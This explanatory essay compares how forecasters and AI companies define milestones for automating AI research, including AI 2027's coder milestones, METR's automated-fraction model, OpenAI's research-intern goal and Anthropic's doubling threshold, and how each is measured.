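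In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland says that an AC, an AI able to replace human coders completely, would probably be much better than they are at most tasks. AI skills are uneven, so an AI reaches the milestone only when its weakest necessary skill is good enough. A real AC is therefore unlikely to resemble the imagined system, which has no strengths beyond the human range.

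Whether an AI system meets these definitions also depends on how much it costs to run. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI with expert-level research skills and running costs similar to those of today's systems in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They estimate that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Suppose the figure is 2 million and the company employs 2,000 researchers. Five per cent of its compute would then support 100,000 equivalents, or 50 per researcher. That would be more than enough for the AC, but well short of the 900 per researcher in AI 2027's deployment terms.

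### The superhuman coder as an amount of labour

The AI Futures Project kept the superhuman coder (SC) as a secondary milestone, but now defines it by comparison with a hypothetical human workforce. Lifland explains on AXRP that an AI is an SC if a company would be indifferent between having the AI and having 30 copies of each of its own coders, all sped up 30 times. For the AC, the comparison is with just the company's present coders. In both cases the humans work without AI, and Lifland assumes they lose no time adjusting to its absence.

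The wording is easy to misunderstand. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast and worked at METR at the time, first took the SC to be the easier milestone because he thought the AIs were allowed 30 copies and 30 times the speed to match the existing staff. On that reading, an AI far less productive than a human coder would qualify.

In the intended sense, the SC is a quantity of coding labour, equal to that of the company's coders if they were all as good as the best of them and worked 164 times as fast. The model combines this labour with the supply of experiments to calculate how much faster research goes. In the April 2025 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead chose a multiplier of 5 for the SC and entered it into the simulation.

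Lifland recalls that in the new model, unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times as fast. If the throughput equation's weights are set to match that ceiling, the SC's labour makes research about 3.8 times as fast, before any allowance for skill. Calculating the multiplier this way is better than choosing 5 directly, because anyone can change an assumption about experiments or parallel work and see how the multiplier changes. But the result still depends on guesswork, because the ceiling is very uncertain.

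The AI Futures Project says little about why it moved to the AC, except that the AC has "a weaker efficiency requirement". Lifland mentions "various reasons" without listing them. The project explains its changes to the model in more detail. The old timelines model assumed that an AI that doubled the pace of research would double the growth of software efficiency for as long as people used it, even though discoveries get harder. It also left out experiment compute.

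Correcting these and other assumptions moved the SC from January 2027 to December 2031 in a comparison using Lifland's median settings. About two years of the delay come from a smaller estimated effect of AI on research before the milestone. Modelling experiment compute, expecting slower growth in compute and staff, and revising other parameters each add about a year. Both dates are for the SC, so switching to the AC didn't cause the delay. If anything, the switch makes the headline date earlier. Lifland's median for the end of human coding in the new model is late 2030, roughly a year before the SC, though that median comes from many simulations and the SC date from one run with median settings.

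The definitions of the later milestones also changed. The superhuman AI researcher must now match the research taste of a staff whose members are all as good as the top researcher. It may use 1% of the company's compute for this, and must also pass the AC's test using 5%. The research share is smaller because people currently put more labour into coding than into choosing experiments. For the superintelligent AI researcher, the project now measures skill in standard deviations instead of doublings of value. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it.

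The "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI", a new milestone for general ability, must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months and the resources of a large technology company. It doesn't have to do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them on half of the country's AI compute. This limit is more practical than 30 copies per worker, which has no obvious meaning outside a single company.

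### The share of work automated

METR's simpler model has no milestone at which AI can do everything. It divides AI research into tasks and follows the fraction that AI can do, *f*. People work only on the remaining tasks, so *L* researchers provide as much labour as

*L* / (1 − *f*)

researchers would without AI. At 50% automation, labour doubles. At 99%, it is 100 times as great. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032.

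The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and METR's has 8. METR simplified partly because a single assumption in the larger model can move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. That assumption is about whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do is easier than the last. METR's model leaves out task length. It assumes that *f* follows an S-shaped curve as AI systems improve, approaching 100% but never reaching it. Raising *f* from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute, depending on the settings.

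Because *f* never reaches 100%, someone has to choose a cut-off. At 90% automation, labour is 10 times as great, and at 99.9% it is 1,000 times as great. The choice of cut-off therefore does the same job as the two 30s in AI 2027: it sets the amount of labour in advance. It still leaves open how much faster research will go, which the model calculates from

(*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ,

where *C* is compute and α and ζ measure how much labour and compute help. METR's ranges imply that α lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. With the same staff and compute, 99% automation would then make research between 1.6 and 5 times as fast, or 2.5 times with α at 0.2. Most people would expect more than that from "99% automation", which shows how easily a share of work can be mistaken for a speedup.

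The formula also assumes that tasks take almost no time once AI can do them, which is not true of the imagined system. In its July note on researchers' productivity, METR assumes that coding takes about half of their time, so the system could bring *f* to 50% at most. But with one agent per coder, each working at human speed, the system would write code no faster than the staff did before. The researchers would have twice as much time for everything else, but they would still have to wait for the code.

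Measuring *f* is harder than defining it. METR suggests using transcripts of coding agents at work, with one AI judging whether each task succeeded and another judging how long it would have taken a person. It also suggests running randomised trials and asking employees how much more they get done. METR estimated that *f* was between 25% and 50% for January 2026.

Published figures for AI's share of the work vary widely, depending on what they count. Chan and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026 and completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision by August. At OpenAI, agents account for about three-quarters of all working hours if one simply adds agent time to human time. Putting these shares into the formula would give labour multipliers of 5, 1.35 and 4, respectively. None of the shares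 is quite *f*, the share of the work that people would otherwise have had to do.

OpenAI points out that the mix of tasks will also change over time: as AI takes over some tasks, researchers will spend more of their effort on those that are hardest to automate. If AI automates half of a team's work and the team moves entirely to the other half, a new survey of what people do could show that AI does none of it. A milestone defined by the share of work AI does therefore needs a fixed list of tasks, weighted by how much time people spent on them before AI.

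### Types of task

According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set two goals in October 2025: an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that works "under human direction" on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days.

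This definition sets no requirements for speed, cost or number of copies. The imagined system would probably qualify, since the best coder in a company can implement a well-defined experiment over several days. A system with the same abilities and 30 times the speed would also qualify, as would the full workforce of an SC, although the three would affect research very differently.

The definition also leaves out how often the system must succeed and how much help it may have. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose at each level of difficulty that OpenAI measured. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. These tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI says that more complex tasks need more human steering. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the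 figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

None of this contradicts the claim, because "under human direction" allows for interventions. But two companies with equally good systems could reach the milestone many months apart if one counted only unaided successes and the other allowed five corrections per task. Specifying a success rate and a limit on interventions would make the definition much more useful, and OpenAI already collects data on both.

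OpenAI also sorts its agents' work into six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Work in all six phases grew during 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output. This breakdown is better evidence of which human skills still limit research than the length of the longest task, because coding and deciding what the company should study next could each take several days but require very different abilities.

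### The result as the definition

Anthropic's threshold doesn't specify the number of copies, their speed or their share of compute. Any AI would meet it by causing a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, whether through a million cheap coders or one copy with excellent judgement. Because the definition fixes the multiplier at 2, forecasters only have to estimate the date.

Doubling the pace of progress takes a great deal of labour, even though it is a smaller speed-up than AI 2027's 5 and 25. In the AI Futures Model's throughput equation, with the settings that make research about 5 times as fast with an SC, a company would need roughly 40 times as many coders to double the pace of its research through coding alone. In METR's simpler model, AI would have to automate 97% of the work if α is 0.2, and between 86% and 99.9% across METR's range for α. If "progress" includes gains from extra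 compute, and those supply half of the total, software research would have to go three times as fast to double the total, since (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. That would take roughly 400 times as many coders.

The imagined system would probably fall short. The extra coding labour would make research about 15% faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey suggests that raising everyone's engineering to the level of the best would multiply the speed by about 1.4 again, for a total speedup of about 1.6 times.

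It is also easy to pass the threshold on paper by measuring something other than progress. METR's July note uses the formula

*U* = *M*^β,

where *M* is how many times more code researchers produce, β is the share of their time they spend coding, and *U* is how many times more they get done. If they spend half their time coding, four times the code doubles their output. The eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic would be more than enough. But the formula covers what researchers produce, and that can double without doubling the pace of AI progress if experiments are scarce.

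"Attributable to AI" is the hardest part of the threshold to check, because a company can't observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026 as researchers made more use of coding agents, but the company's compute had also grown significantly. An experiment that withheld AI from some researchers could separate the effect of AI from that of compute, but Filan says on AXRP that METR can no longer measure the benefit properly because people don't want to give up their AI tools.

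A "sustained" doubling of research speed can also mean either that AI keeps making a company's research twice as fast as its staff could manage alone, or that the company's research stays at twice its old pace. These differ if discoveries become harder to make, because the company's pace will then fall below twice the old rate even though AI is helping as much as ever. The AI Futures Project confused the two in its old timelines model, which is partly why the model's dates were too early.

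### Choosing a definition

A fixed workforce is the easiest to use in a survey, because nobody has to work out how many AIs the company would have. But estimates for one fixed workforce don't transfer easily to another. To compare their forecast with AI 2027's, Davidson and Houlden had to treat ASARA and the SC as roughly equivalent. They then estimated that the superintelligent AI researcher is about six years of ordinary progress above ASARA, which would mean AI 2027 forecasts six years of progress in eight months. On that basis, their model gives about a 20% chance of an acceleration faster than AI 2027's median. They describe the comparison as very rough, and one reason is that the two starting points differ in skill.

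The replacement test is the best compromise for forecasting. It doesn't assume a speedup, and a model can calculate one from assumptions that other people can change. But the test is very hard to observe, because no company is likely to dismiss its coders to find out whether it has an AC. Forecasters therefore rely on the length of tasks that AI can complete, and they disagree about how long those tasks must be. In the December 2025 update, Kokotajlo asks whether an 80% success rate on one-month tasks would be enough or whether the tasks would have to take 100 years.

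A company or regulator deciding when to tighten safeguards can't wait for agreement about what an AC is, and it may care more about a rapid acceleration than about which system caused it. A result such as Anthropic's 2x is then the most relevant threshold, but the evidence for it may arrive only after a period of fast progress. Task-based milestones give earlier warning and are easier to test, but they reveal little about speed.

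Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report several indicators instead of one. These include the share of research contributions that come from AI, improvements in algorithmic efficiency, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI workers. The spending figures would be especially useful for comparing milestones. An outside forecaster could combine them with the number and speed of a company's agents to work out how far the company was from AI 2027's threshold of 30 by 30 on 5%, even if the company used a different definition.
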